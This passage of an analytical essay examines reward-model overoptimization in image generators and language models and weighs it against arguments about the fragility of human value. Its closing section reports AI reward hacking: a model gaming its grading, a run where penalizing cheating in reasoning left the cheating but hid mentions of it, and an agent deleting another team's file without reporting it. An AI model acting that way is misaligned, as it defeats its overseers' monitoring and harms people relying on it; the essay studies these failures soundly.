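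A separate scorer can still make overoptimization worse by adding its own errors to exploit, as the twin classifiers and the adversarial searches against reward models showed. Switching to DPO removes those errors but leaves the gaps in the comparisons, and the developer loses the scorer's check on the model's new answers during training.

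## Image generators optimized against reward models

RLHF-trained language models differ from guided image generators in two ways. They produce text instead of images, and RLHF changes the model's weights, while guidance steers a fixed generator. Since 2023, researchers have also trained image generators against learned scorers, much as developers train language models against reward models. These trained generators help separate the effects of the two differences. If they share a failure with guided generators but not with language models, it probably comes from the medium. If they share a failure with language models but not with guided generators, it probably comes from the training.

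### Training a diffusion model on a reward

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so it needs to know how probable each output was. For a language model, this is the product of the token probabilities. The probability of a finished picture is much harder to calculate, because a diffusion model could have reached it through countless sequences of noisy images. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), repeats three operations:

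1. The generator makes a picture in 50 steps, each time drawing a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian, whose probabilities are easy to compute.
2. The scorer rates the finished picture, and the program subtracts the average score for that prompt to get *r*.
3. The program changes the generator's weights in the direction *r* · (sum over steps of the gradient of log *p*(next image | current image)).

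When a picture scores above the average for its prompt, training therefore makes every step that led to it more likely. The formula uses the gradient of the generator's log-probabilities but not the scorer's gradient, so the scorer can be any program that returns a number.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) do use the scorer's gradient in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Their method, DRaFT, calculates how the score changes with each pixel and how each pixel changes with the generator's weights, then combines the two. It uses the result to update the weights, whereas classifier guidance uses a scorer's gradient to alter a single picture. Tracing the calculation back through all 50 generation steps made the gradients explode, and using only the last step worked much better.

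Researchers used both DRaFT and DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score highly on the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network that estimates how people would rate a picture from 1 to 10. The fastest version of DRaFT, which uses the predictor's gradients, raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which learns by trial and error.

DDPO raised the score more than guidance did. For the prompt "wolf", the average score was 5.95 for the original generator, 6.14 with guidance from the same predictor, and 6.63 after DDPO training. This comparison used 50 pictures. Guidance was run at one recommended setting, so stronger guidance might have narrowed the gap.

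### Noise, turtles and mice

Training the generator on the aesthetic predictor's scores turned its natural-looking animals into artistic drawings. The highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks, so the predictor had probably learned a real preference for art, which the generator then exaggerated. Language models similarly exaggerate preferences for length and headings.

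When Black and colleagues rewarded an image generator for large JPEG files, it eventually produced noise with no recognizable content. Noise really is hard to compress, and JPEG compression is a fixed algorithm with no learned errors to exploit. In another test, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched a prompt asking for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. This exploits an error in the scorer that a person can see immediately.

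DRaFT's pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. When Clark and colleagues rewarded pictures that JPEG compresses badly, the overoptimized pictures filled with fine texture and lost their meaning. One showed an octopus with more than eight arms. DDPO had earlier produced similar pictures without using the scorer's gradient. The two groups used the same base generator and nearly the same reward, which makes this the closest available comparison. It suggests that access to the gradient affects how soon pictures deteriorate more than how they look afterward.

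Clark and colleagues also trained the generator to make the image classifier ResNet-50 misclassify its pictures. They gave the generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when ResNet-50 classified the picture as "cat". The animals kept their shape but had cat-like textures. In the burger-and-banana attack described earlier, guidance made a ResNet-50 misclassify pictures while barely changing them. One likely reason for the difference is that guidance can tailor tiny changes to each picture, while DRaFT trains a small set of added weights that must work for all of them.

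*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites a hypothesis that access to reward gradients makes a generator more likely to exploit its scorer. But generators have also exploited their scorers in training that used only the scores. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), ordinary GRPO training kept raising the score from HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between generated pictures, while the pictures became badly oversaturated and began to collapse at around step 160. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports grid-like patterns after training with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators.

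Clark and colleagues blamed the near-identical pictures on deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves instead that the collapse follows from maximizing the average reward, whatever the reward is. Korbak and his co-authors had made the same point about language models. Clark and colleagues had tried to fix the problem by randomly disabling up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training, but the pictures still converged. The proof explains why this failed, since the predictor averaged over these random changes is just another reward with its own maximum. But the proof explains only why the pictures are alike. A generator trained on a perfect reward would settle on a picture that people love, so an ugly result still requires a flawed reward.

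Much of the gain on one reward model also fails to carry over to another. The original generator had an average HPSv2 score of 0.270. Training on HPSv2 raised this to 0.354, while training on PickScore, another version of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices, raised it to only 0.287, a gain about a fifth as large. Part of the difference is probably due to taste, because the two reward models were trained on different people's choices, and HPSv2 gives higher scores to more colourful pictures.

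### Held-out judges during training

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, plotted proxy and gold scores during training, as Gao and colleagues had for text. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, without a KL penalty, on three proxies. The first, GenEval, uses rules to check the number, colour and position of objects. The second checks whether the generator has written the requested words correctly, and the third is PickScore. The final gold score is the average of scores from three other reward models, scaled so that the original generator scores 1.00. The last column gives the gold score for a corrected version of the training algorithm at a similar proxy score.

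| Proxy | Proxy score, before and after | Gold score after training | Gold score, corrected algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Written words | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

The curves for the first two proxies have the familiar shape, with the proxy score rising as the gold score falls. In the writing task, letters covered more and more of the picture until little of the scene remained. Neither proxy measures beauty or realism, so optimization could reduce both without exploiting any error in the proxy. Selecting summaries by ROUGE had a similar effect.

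The PickScore result is more worrying because the gold score rose even as the pictures got worse. Faces became almost identical from one picture to the next, and bodies were distorted. Two of the three judge models, HPSv2 and ImageReward, were trained on human preferences between generated pictures, as PickScore was, so they may miss the same flaws. All three score each picture separately, so they can't penalize repetition across pictures.

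Results from the corrected algorithm show that the scorer did not cause all the damage. PPO and GRPO divide an output's probability under the new weights by its probability under the old ones, and stop rewarding further increases once this ratio passes a limit. Wang and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO's ratios were biased downwards, so the limit never restrained updates in favour of high-scoring pictures. Correcting the ratios and balancing the updates across denoising steps preserved more quality at nearly the same proxy score. In any model, including a language model, the average logarithm of this ratio is minus a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. Only the size of the bias and its variation between steps can therefore be specific to image generation, although the researchers attribute the bias itself to the Gaussian steps of diffusion models.

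Hong and colleagues' experiment is a useful test of whether the medium matters, because their generator, Janus-Pro, generates a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates text. They trained it by reinforcement learning on a human-preference scorer called HPS, an object detector, a model that checks pictures against their prompts, and a combination of HPS and the detector. Each single reward mainly improved related measures and worsened others. Training on HPS produced garish colours, while the detector led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. Every reward also led to physical impossibilities, such as duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

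The scorers often failed to detect these defects. The researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had a visible defect. HPS gave the defect-free picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, and ImageReward did best of the existing scorers at 68%. The researchers then used about 200 labelled pictures to find a good prompt for a vision-language model, which reached 80%.

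Adding this new scorer to the reward raised GPT-4o's realism rating of the images in every configuration. For the 7-billion-parameter generator, training on HPS alone lowered the rating from 0.55 to 0.47, while adding the new scorer raised it to 0.66. For the 1-billion-parameter generator, even HPS alone raised the rating, so the early gains from training can outweigh the defects.

A similar trade-off appears when the generator's weights stay fixed. *MIRA* (2025) optimizes images during sampling, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. Weakening the penalty raised the reward but lowered the CLIP score, which measured how well the images matched their prompts.

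### From panda to lion

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* (ICML 2026) examines how far a reward can shift a fixed generator's images from what it would otherwise produce. The generator takes one of ImageNet's thousand classes as input. The researchers gave it one class, such as a panda, while a reward model steered the image towards a prompt for another, such as a lion. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), which uses a generator from the same source, explains that the prompt is not an input to the network and affects the image only through the reward.

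The study covers 50 pairs of classes, ordered by the CLIP distance between their names. Steering worked between similar classes. A held-out classifier gave pictures steered from panda to lion an 81% probability of being lions. Beyond a certain distance, the HPSv2 score stayed high, at 0.34, close to its value when the class and prompt matched, but two held-out classifiers gave the requested class a probability of only about 14%. ImageReward fell to −0.71, from +0.30 for matched classes, and another vision network, DINOv2, placed the pictures far from both classes. Steering with PickScore produced the same pattern.

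The exponential formula suggests why distance matters. Two pictures with equal scores keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the prior, even if one is a real example of the target and the other is a fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator asked for pandas would draw a lion with probability e^(−20) and a fake lion with the same score with probability e^(−30). Real lions would then appear about 22,000 times as often as fakes at any strength. If the target were instead a teapot, with probability e^(−60), and its fakes still had probability e^(−30), fakes would appear e^(30) times as often as real teapots. Guidance only approximates the formula, so this is at best part of the explanation.

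The researchers also added a classifier's output to the reward. This kept pictures closer to a recognizable class but lowered the steering score, so they call it a trade-off rather than a fix. They caution that they tested only one generator and that all four of their checks share CLIP-style pretraining, so they treat the checks as proxies for the truth.

The shared ancestry casts more doubt on the successes than on the failures. Judges with the same errors as HPSv2 would tend to approve the pictures it wrongly scored highly, but these judges rejected them. The 81% for lions is easier to doubt, because a related classifier might accept lion-like textures on a panda. Human ratings would settle both cases.

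### Gao's generator without faces

The distant pairs resemble a prediction that Leo Gao made in his 2022 exchange with Cannell. Suppose someone trains a diffusion model on every kind of image except those with faces, then uses classifier guidance to make it draw faces. Gao expected that it would be extremely difficult or impossible to get good faces that weren't weird and nightmarish. The prediction follows from his concern that staying near the prior sacrifices quality to make outputs more typical.

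The ICML study supports the general idea that guidance gets less reliable as the target moves away from the prior, but it doesn't test the prediction itself. Its generator had trained on all thousand classes, so it could already draw the animal or object that the reward targeted. That should make the task easier than Gao's. But requesting a panda may suppress teapots more thoroughly than removing faces from the training data would suppress faces, because a generator trained without human faces might still have learned eyes, skin and the heads of dogs.

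The cause of failure may also differ. HPSv2 gave high scores to the bad pictures, so steering toward higher scores was unlikely to improve them. Gao's argument would apply even with an excellent scorer, because a prior that has never included faces could prevent the generator from producing good ones.

Black and colleagues' original generator never produced a successful picture of "a dolphin riding a bike". *DiffExp* (2025) reports that reward training on this prompt alone changed only the style and never produced a picture with a bicycle. When Black and colleagues trained on many animals and activities together, results on such difficult prompts improved. This gives some support to Cannell's argument that a model retrained on its own outputs would eventually learn to do new things, but the generator had presumably seen both dolphins and bicycles before and only had to learn to combine them.

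A direct test would need two generators with the same design, one trained on a full image collection and the other on the same collection without faces. Researchers would have to remove even the faces in crowds, paintings and statues, and decide what to do about animal faces. Many generators, including the one in *Steered Not Stirred*, work on compressed images and use a separate network to turn them into pixels, so that network would also have to train without faces. Researchers could then guide both generators with the same scorer at a range of weights and ask people to rate the images.

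Researchers should repeat the test with an ordinary scorer and an adversarially trained one. If the generator that had never seen faces produced good ones with the adversarially trained scorer, then the ordinary scorer would have caused the failures that occurred with it. If that generator still produced only monsters while the other generator produced normal faces, Gao's explanation would look right.

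### Medium and method

The optimization method seems to determine how far and how quickly outputs move. In both media, the most extreme results, such as pure noise and the garbled Reddit summaries, came from prolonged training of the generator, while images guided at high weights mostly stayed realistic. Convergence on a single output comes from maximizing average reward without a penalty, so it should affect text as well. Gradient access speeds up optimization, and guidance that applies the gradient to individual images can also fool a classifier with almost invisible changes.

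Whether ordinary training produces visible defects seems to depend more on the medium. Overoptimized text usually stays readable, perhaps partly because language models generate discrete tokens and are trained without reward gradients. But both are also true of Janus-Pro, and its images still merged people with bears.

Differences between the scorers may be the better explanation. A reward model for text usually starts as a language model, which has already learned what fluent writing looks like. In the gibberish experiment described earlier, the reward model gave random tokens very low scores. Many image scorers start from CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, a task that rarely requires checking the number of limbs. If this is right, the difference comes from today's scorers as much as from images themselves, and better scorers should reduce it, as the one trained to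 spot defects did.

Persuasive mistakes depend more on the medium. Human raters can spot a third arm at a glance, so they can supply the missing labels for defective pictures much more easily than for misleading text.

These conclusions are rough because no experiment has matched the strength of optimization between text and images. The image studies mostly report training steps or reward, while the text studies report KL divergence. Several of the worst image results also came from runs without a KL penalty.

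## What the differences imply for the fragility of value

The argument that a slightly wrong model of human values leads to disaster when something optimizes it strongly has four premises:

1. A learned scorer of human values will have errors.
2. Strong optimization will find those errors.
3. The outcomes it finds will be nearly worthless, and not just worse than they could have been.
4. A capable agent will optimize that hard.

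Experiments on text and images show that scorers usually have errors and that optimization usually finds them, although a search that stays near its prior can miss errors that a deliberate attack would find. The experiments are weaker evidence about whether the outcome would be worthless, because people can judge whether a picture or an answer is worthless but can't measure the value of a whole future this way. They also provide very little evidence about how hard a capable agent would optimize, because the researchers chose the amount of optimization.

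One result relevant to agents is that the larger language model in Gao and colleagues' experiment did not overoptimize sooner than the smaller one. The researchers suggest that if RLHF works like Bayesian inference, a larger model may only be a more accurate prior and may not optimize the reward model any harder. If so, capability alone doesn't make optimization stronger. But both models were tiny by 2026 standards.

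### Two ways to be slightly wrong

Suppose that a scorer *s* is never more than ε away from the true value V, for any possible outcome. Let *x*\* be the best outcome and *y* the one with the highest score. Then

V(*y*) ≥ *s*(*y*) − ε ≥ *s*(*x*\*) − ε ≥ V(*x*\*) − 2ε

Even perfect optimization therefore loses at most 2ε. If "slightly wrong" means slightly wrong everywhere, value isn't fragile at all.

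Developers can't check for that kind of accuracy by testing samples, though. If outcomes vary continuously, a scorer can pass any such test and still give its top score to the worst possible outcome. For example, it could match the true value function except for a spike at the worst outcome, high enough to be the maximum and narrow enough that the test almost never samples it.

This proves that disastrous scorers exist, but not that training produces them. Estimating how likely training is to produce one would require knowing which functions neural networks tend to learn, and the experiments with reward models give mixed evidence. The highest-scoring one-word answers were sensible, but long gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers. The scorer seems to have been safe to maximize over a small set of outputs but not over an enormous one, and the set of possible futures is larger than either.

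### How a small error can cost everything

Grace objected that the examples in *Value is Fragile* remove a whole component of value, while learning from data produces small errors. Gao and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some features that matter. Under certain conditions, optimizing that proxy causes an unlimited loss, whatever the optimization method. That result fits Yudkowsky's examples, but it doesn't answer Grace's objection, because the proxy is missing whole features and not just slightly wrong about them.

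A proxy can include everything and still fail. Suppose an agent divides a budget between medicine, with share *x*, and food, with share 1 − *x*. People need both, so let the true value be √(*x*(1 − *x*)), which is highest at an even split and zero if either is missing. Consider two proxies that overrate medicine by the same small amount:

| Proxy | Share spent on medicine | True value lost |
|---|---|---|
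| *x*^0.51 · (1 − *x*)^0.49 | 51% | 0.02% |
| 0.51*x* + 0.49(1 − *x*) | 100% | 100% |

The proxies have equally accurate weights, but the second is disastrous because it treats medicine as a substitute for food, so the whole budget goes to whichever has even a slight advantage. A network could learn something like this from budgets that all had too little medicine, since more medicine was always better in those examples.

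Reward models make this kind of mistake with length and formatting, but the answers don't become worthless. A list that should have been a paragraph still contains the information, so these features are not like food and medicine. Experiments on reward models can't settle whether human values are more like the budget or the list.

### Reward units and lost value

Gold reward is measured in standard deviations of one judge's scores, counted from the starting model's average, so a fall of a few units doesn't show how much value the optimization destroys. A gold reward below zero means that the answers are worse than the starting model's, but not that they are worthless. If the scores are roughly normal, about 2% of the starting model's own answers scored below −2.

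The scores also come from a model trained on comparisons, which record how reliably people prefer one answer to another, not how much better the preferred answer is. Under the usual assumption, a gap of 3 between two unscaled scores means people prefer the higher-scored answer 95% of the time. Nearly everyone would prefer a recipe without spelling mistakes to the same recipe with them, so the gap between their scores would be large even though the mistakes matter little. If two answers about a medicine differ only in the dose, and raters don't notice that one dose is dangerous, the gap would be close to zero.

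Suppose three answers have gold scores of 1, 0 and −2. Their value to the reader might be 10, 9 and 8, or 10, 9 and minus a million. Both sets put the answers in the same order, and the proxy's training labels in Gao's experiment contained only that order.

A language model's answer differs even more from a future shaped by an agent's actions. A reader can ignore a bad summary and read the original post, losing at most some time and the benefit of a good summary. An agent's action may be irreversible and may affect people who never saw the score. Gao and colleagues point out that the falling term in their formulas implies an unbounded loss of utility in the limit of optimization. But that limit lies far beyond their data, and the quantity that falls without bound is the gold model's score. Translating that fall into a loss of value would require an independent account of what is at stake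 in each output, which is most of what the dispute about fragility concerns.

### Which way the differences push

Overoptimized text usually stays readable, while the best-known overoptimized images are grotesque. One interpretation is that overoptimization does less harm in text. In ordinary overoptimized runs, people still agreed with the reward model about which answer was better in about four out of five pairs. This is evidence against the premise that optimization finds nearly worthless outcomes, at least at the strengths developers use.

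The other interpretation is that the harm is harder to notice. A garbled summary does little damage because anyone can see the problem and stop using the model. Total harm depends on how bad each output is and on how many people rely on such outputs before somebody objects. To use invented numbers, a grotesque failure that does 10 units of harm per use and lasts for 10 uses does 100 units in total, while a persuasive mistake that does 1 unit per use and lasts for 10,000 uses does 10,000. Readable failures look less like the worthless futures Yudkowsky described, but they also weaken the main safeguard, which is people noticing errors and correcting them. For a system that acts on a large scale, the weaker safeguard seems to matter more.

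Errors that several scorers share also count both for and against the fragility of value. They strengthen the premise that optimization will find errors, because ensembles neither remove nor reveal them. However, many of these errors started as human preferences, such as a taste for long or agreeable answers. A future shaped by exaggerated human tastes could be very bad, as the example of a mind that repeats one perfect experience forever was meant to show, but it would at least begin from something people like. That need not be true of errors peculiar to one network, or of shared errors that come from how networks extrapolate, such as the high scores for very short news summaries.

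Because overoptimization can occur without a separate scorer, the conclusion that value is fragile applies more generally. It does not require a search that finds a scorer's flaws if probability can drift onto answers that the data leave unconstrained. This drift need not favour the answers a scorer would overrate most. It gives little reason to expect the worst possible outcome or to be confident of a good one.

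### What a reference model can limit

A reference model provides the clearest protection, but how much it provides depends on how the policy's departure from it is limited. Suppose the reference model would produce some disastrous output once in a billion draws. Best-of-60,000 sampling raises that chance to at most 6 in 100,000, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats by the usual formula. A policy limited only to a KL divergence of 10 nats could produce the disaster about half the time, by moving half of its probability onto that one output. A developer who reports only "10 nats" therefore says little about the risk of rare disasters, because that risk also depends on how the policy's probabilities changed.

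Limits on each decision also constrain an agent less over long tasks. If an agent may at most double the probability of each decision, then over 30 decisions it can make a plan about a billion times more likely than it was originally. The image and text experiments mostly measure single outputs, so they understate how much small departures can add up over many decisions.

Another participant in the debate about faces raised the separate problem that the prior itself may contain dangerous actions. He discussed *quantilizers*, systems that imitate human actions but choose only among those that score well. He noted that "Build an expected utility maximizer" is something a person might try and would probably score well. Limiting a system's distance from human behaviour doesn't exclude actions that humans are already fairly likely to take. Guided image generators have no close counterpart to this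 problem, because an ordinary photograph doesn't start any further process.

### Typicality and quality

Gao objects that relying on the prior gains safety by giving up unusual good outcomes. He thinks most good futures would look strange to us today, so a system that must stay close to the familiar can't reach them. He adds that an AI with an imperfect model of the world would in practice stay close to familiar *plans*, so it couldn't do anything very different from what people have done before.

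A limit on how much a model may raise an output's probability applies equally to rare disasters and rare successes. If the reference model would produce a cure for some disease once in a billion draws, best-of-60,000 sampling would find it at most 6 times in 100,000, and the same bound applies to an equally rare disaster. The limit matters more for plans than for faces, because people are usually content with a typical face.

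Cannell replied that the planning model would train on its own simulated plans and so gradually learn to do new things. He added that humans don't have much difficulty planning strange futures. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about capability, but it removes some of the safety. Each time developers retrain the planner on its own selected plans, those plans become the new prior. If each round can make a plan up to 60,000 times more likely, two rounds can make it up to 3.6 billion times more likely, enough to make a one-in-a-billion plan routine. People would then be protected only by the scorer that selects the plans in each round and by whoever checks the scorer.

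Johnston, another commenter, objected that, given everything he knew about machine learning, it would be extraordinary if every increase in regularization made performance worse. He is right whenever the scorer is imperfect and optimization has gone past the point where true value peaks. In the toy example with three outputs, reducing the optimization strength from 3 to 2 brings the model closer to the prior and raises the expected true value from −0.55 to 0.32.

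Gao can accept Johnston's point, which shows that a developer can often make an overoptimized model both safer and better. With a perfect scorer, increasing the penalty would never raise expected quality, and with an imperfect one the same holds before the peak. Past the peak, a larger penalty doesn't sacrifice quality, but it can only bring quality back to the peak, and the scorer's errors determine how high that is. Gao is concerned with the gap between that peak and the quality a trustworthy scorer would allow, which no experiment has measured for outcomes that are both unprecedented and good.

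### A planner that samples

Cannell's strongest argument concerns what kind of failure to expect. His *diffusion planner* would combine a generator of realistic plans with a judge of good ones, as guided image generation does with pictures, and sample from

*p*(plan | good) ∝ *p*(plan) · *p*(good | plan)

Improving the generator makes plans more realistic, and improving the judge makes them meet their target more often. Neither improvement involves searching for the plan with the highest score. A developer could set the guidance weight too high, but Cannell compares this to building a great AI and then deliberately crippling it. The result would be an unrealistic plan that wouldn't work, much like a distorted face in image generation.

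He does consider one failure dangerous, in which someone asks for a picture of a happy person and gets an ultra-realistic picture of a corpse. This would happen if a strong generator were paired with a judge too weak to tell good outcomes from bad. He finds this unlikely because networks could recognize images at a superhuman level long before they could generate realistic ones. If the same pattern holds for plans, we should have good judges of plans before we have good planners.

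The evidence from images supports part of this account. Guidance at a high weight tends to exaggerate and repeat features, and the most grotesque pictures come from searches with little or no prior. But in a deliberate attack, guidance also produced a convincing burger that a classifier labelled a banana, which is the realistic kind of failure. Ordinary training has produced something similar in language models. A fluent, well-argued wrong answer is much closer to Cannell's realistic corpse than to a distorted face. Given which failures he considers dangerous, the text results should worry him more than the images do.

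His assumption that judging is easier than generating also looks less secure than it did in 2022. The preference scorer HPS could barely distinguish defective pictures from sound ones, and people are often weak judges of long arguments and programs. A developer could also choose too high a guidance weight by mistake. In the GLIDE experiment, choosing the method with the better CLIP score would have meant choosing the one people liked less.

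Another commenter doubted that the best planners would work by sampling. He said that diffusion planning was far worse than Monte Carlo tree search at finding rare plans with large effects. Tree search, which game-playing programs use, explores many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. He added that it optimizes so hard that it exploits errors in most models of the world it is given. Cannell answered that tree search wouldn't scale to general intelligence. This disagreement bears on whether a capable agent will optimize hard enough to cause a disaster. Cannell's design could avoid this, but developers will use it only if it performs well enough to compete.

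### Knowing and caring

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the argument about faces missed the point. He said a very capable AI would learn what humans value, just as it would learn physics, but it wouldn't care about those values. On this view, Grace's face generators show that networks can learn complicated concepts, which Habryka never doubted, but they don't show which concept a system will act on.

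Cannell answered that the older argument had been about learning as well. He cited Bill Hibbard's proposal that machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then make happiness their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a recognizer better than any human wouldn't mistake those for happy people. For Cannell, the question was whether a learned recognizer could be accurate enough, early enough, to serve as the AI's goal. Another commenter supported him by quoting Yudkowsky, who in 2008 called the real problem "one of communication", meaning that training examples can't fully convey a category like "good".

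The two sides are talking about different parts of a system. An RLHF-trained language model uses its knowledge of what people want to predict and write text, but it also has tendencies reinforced by the reward model's scores. Its knowledge can be excellent even when those tendencies follow the reward model's mistakes. A similar gap has appeared in direct preference training, where a model's accuracy at predicting which answers people preferred had almost no relation to the quality of its own answers. Grace's distance *d* could therefore be small when measured on a system's knowledge but large when measured on its behavior.

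Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect such a gap. He wrote that an AI predicting human approval will naturally group bribes and deception with the things people call moral, because all of them win approval. The programs that learned to pass a student's few simple tests are a small example of this.

Habryka granted that the AIs of 2022 were surprisingly good at learning fuzzy human concepts while still incompetent at many other tasks. His strongest point was his doubt that AIs would understand goodness fully while people could still change the AIs' goals, since even a very smart human can't yet say what people would value after long reflection. Experiments on scorers can't test whether he is right, but they do show that Cannell's alternative, making a learned recognizer the goal, requires a recognizer that stays accurate after the system has trained against it.

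### Gaming the grader

In the cases so far, the scorer's errors existed before optimization found them. An agent could also create new errors by changing how it is graded. Gao and colleagues did not study this case, which they call adversarial Goodhart and define as the policy actively manipulating the proxy. They thought their models weren't powerful enough to do it. They warned that their laws might break down once models were powerful enough, and that the manipulation might bring abrupt changes that interrupt the trends.

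The exponential formula shows why the change could be abrupt. Suppose the toy example had a fourth output, which scores 100 by tampering with the grader and has a prior probability of one in a billion. It would appear about 0.3% of the time at strength 0.15, 32% at 0.2, and about 99% at 0.25. The original bad output reached 72% only at a strength of 4. With tampering available, the true value would collapse before the good output had become much more common, so there would be hardly any sign of the collapse in the early part of the curve.

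Training might never sample an answer that has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, so it might never reinforce one. But a model that understands how its grader works is more likely to try manipulating it, which gives training more chances to reinforce the attempt. This is the main way greater capability could strengthen the argument for fragility, even if larger models don't otherwise overoptimize faster.

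*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. The paper also reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, and describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

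*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If cheating itself also rose by 26%, every 100 cases at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned cases rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

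Training penalized one visible sign of cheating in the model's reasoning, and that sign became rarer without any reduction in the cheating. This could have happened without the model intending to hide anything. It is ordinary overoptimization, but it spoiled a measure that people could have used to detect the problem. This readable failure is more worrying than extra headings because someone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

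Some models behave this way far more often than others. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes tests that the AI safety firm Gray Swan published in December 2026. Each agent went through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%.

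Gray Swan's broad definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. That agent neglected something its instructions left out, which is closer to Yudkowsky's missing component than to an attack on a grader. The overall rates therefore don't measure how often the agents manipulated their scorers.

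These results count against the idea that more capable agents inevitably game their tasks more, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest public models and had the lowest rate of gaming. How developers train an agent evidently matters a great deal. But a low average is less reassuring about the risk of disaster than about everyday reliability. An agent with a rate of 0.8% would game about 8 of every 1,000 such tasks, and the harm would depend on which tasks it gamed. A model that gamed its grader only when nobody was likely to notice would also do well on a test like this.
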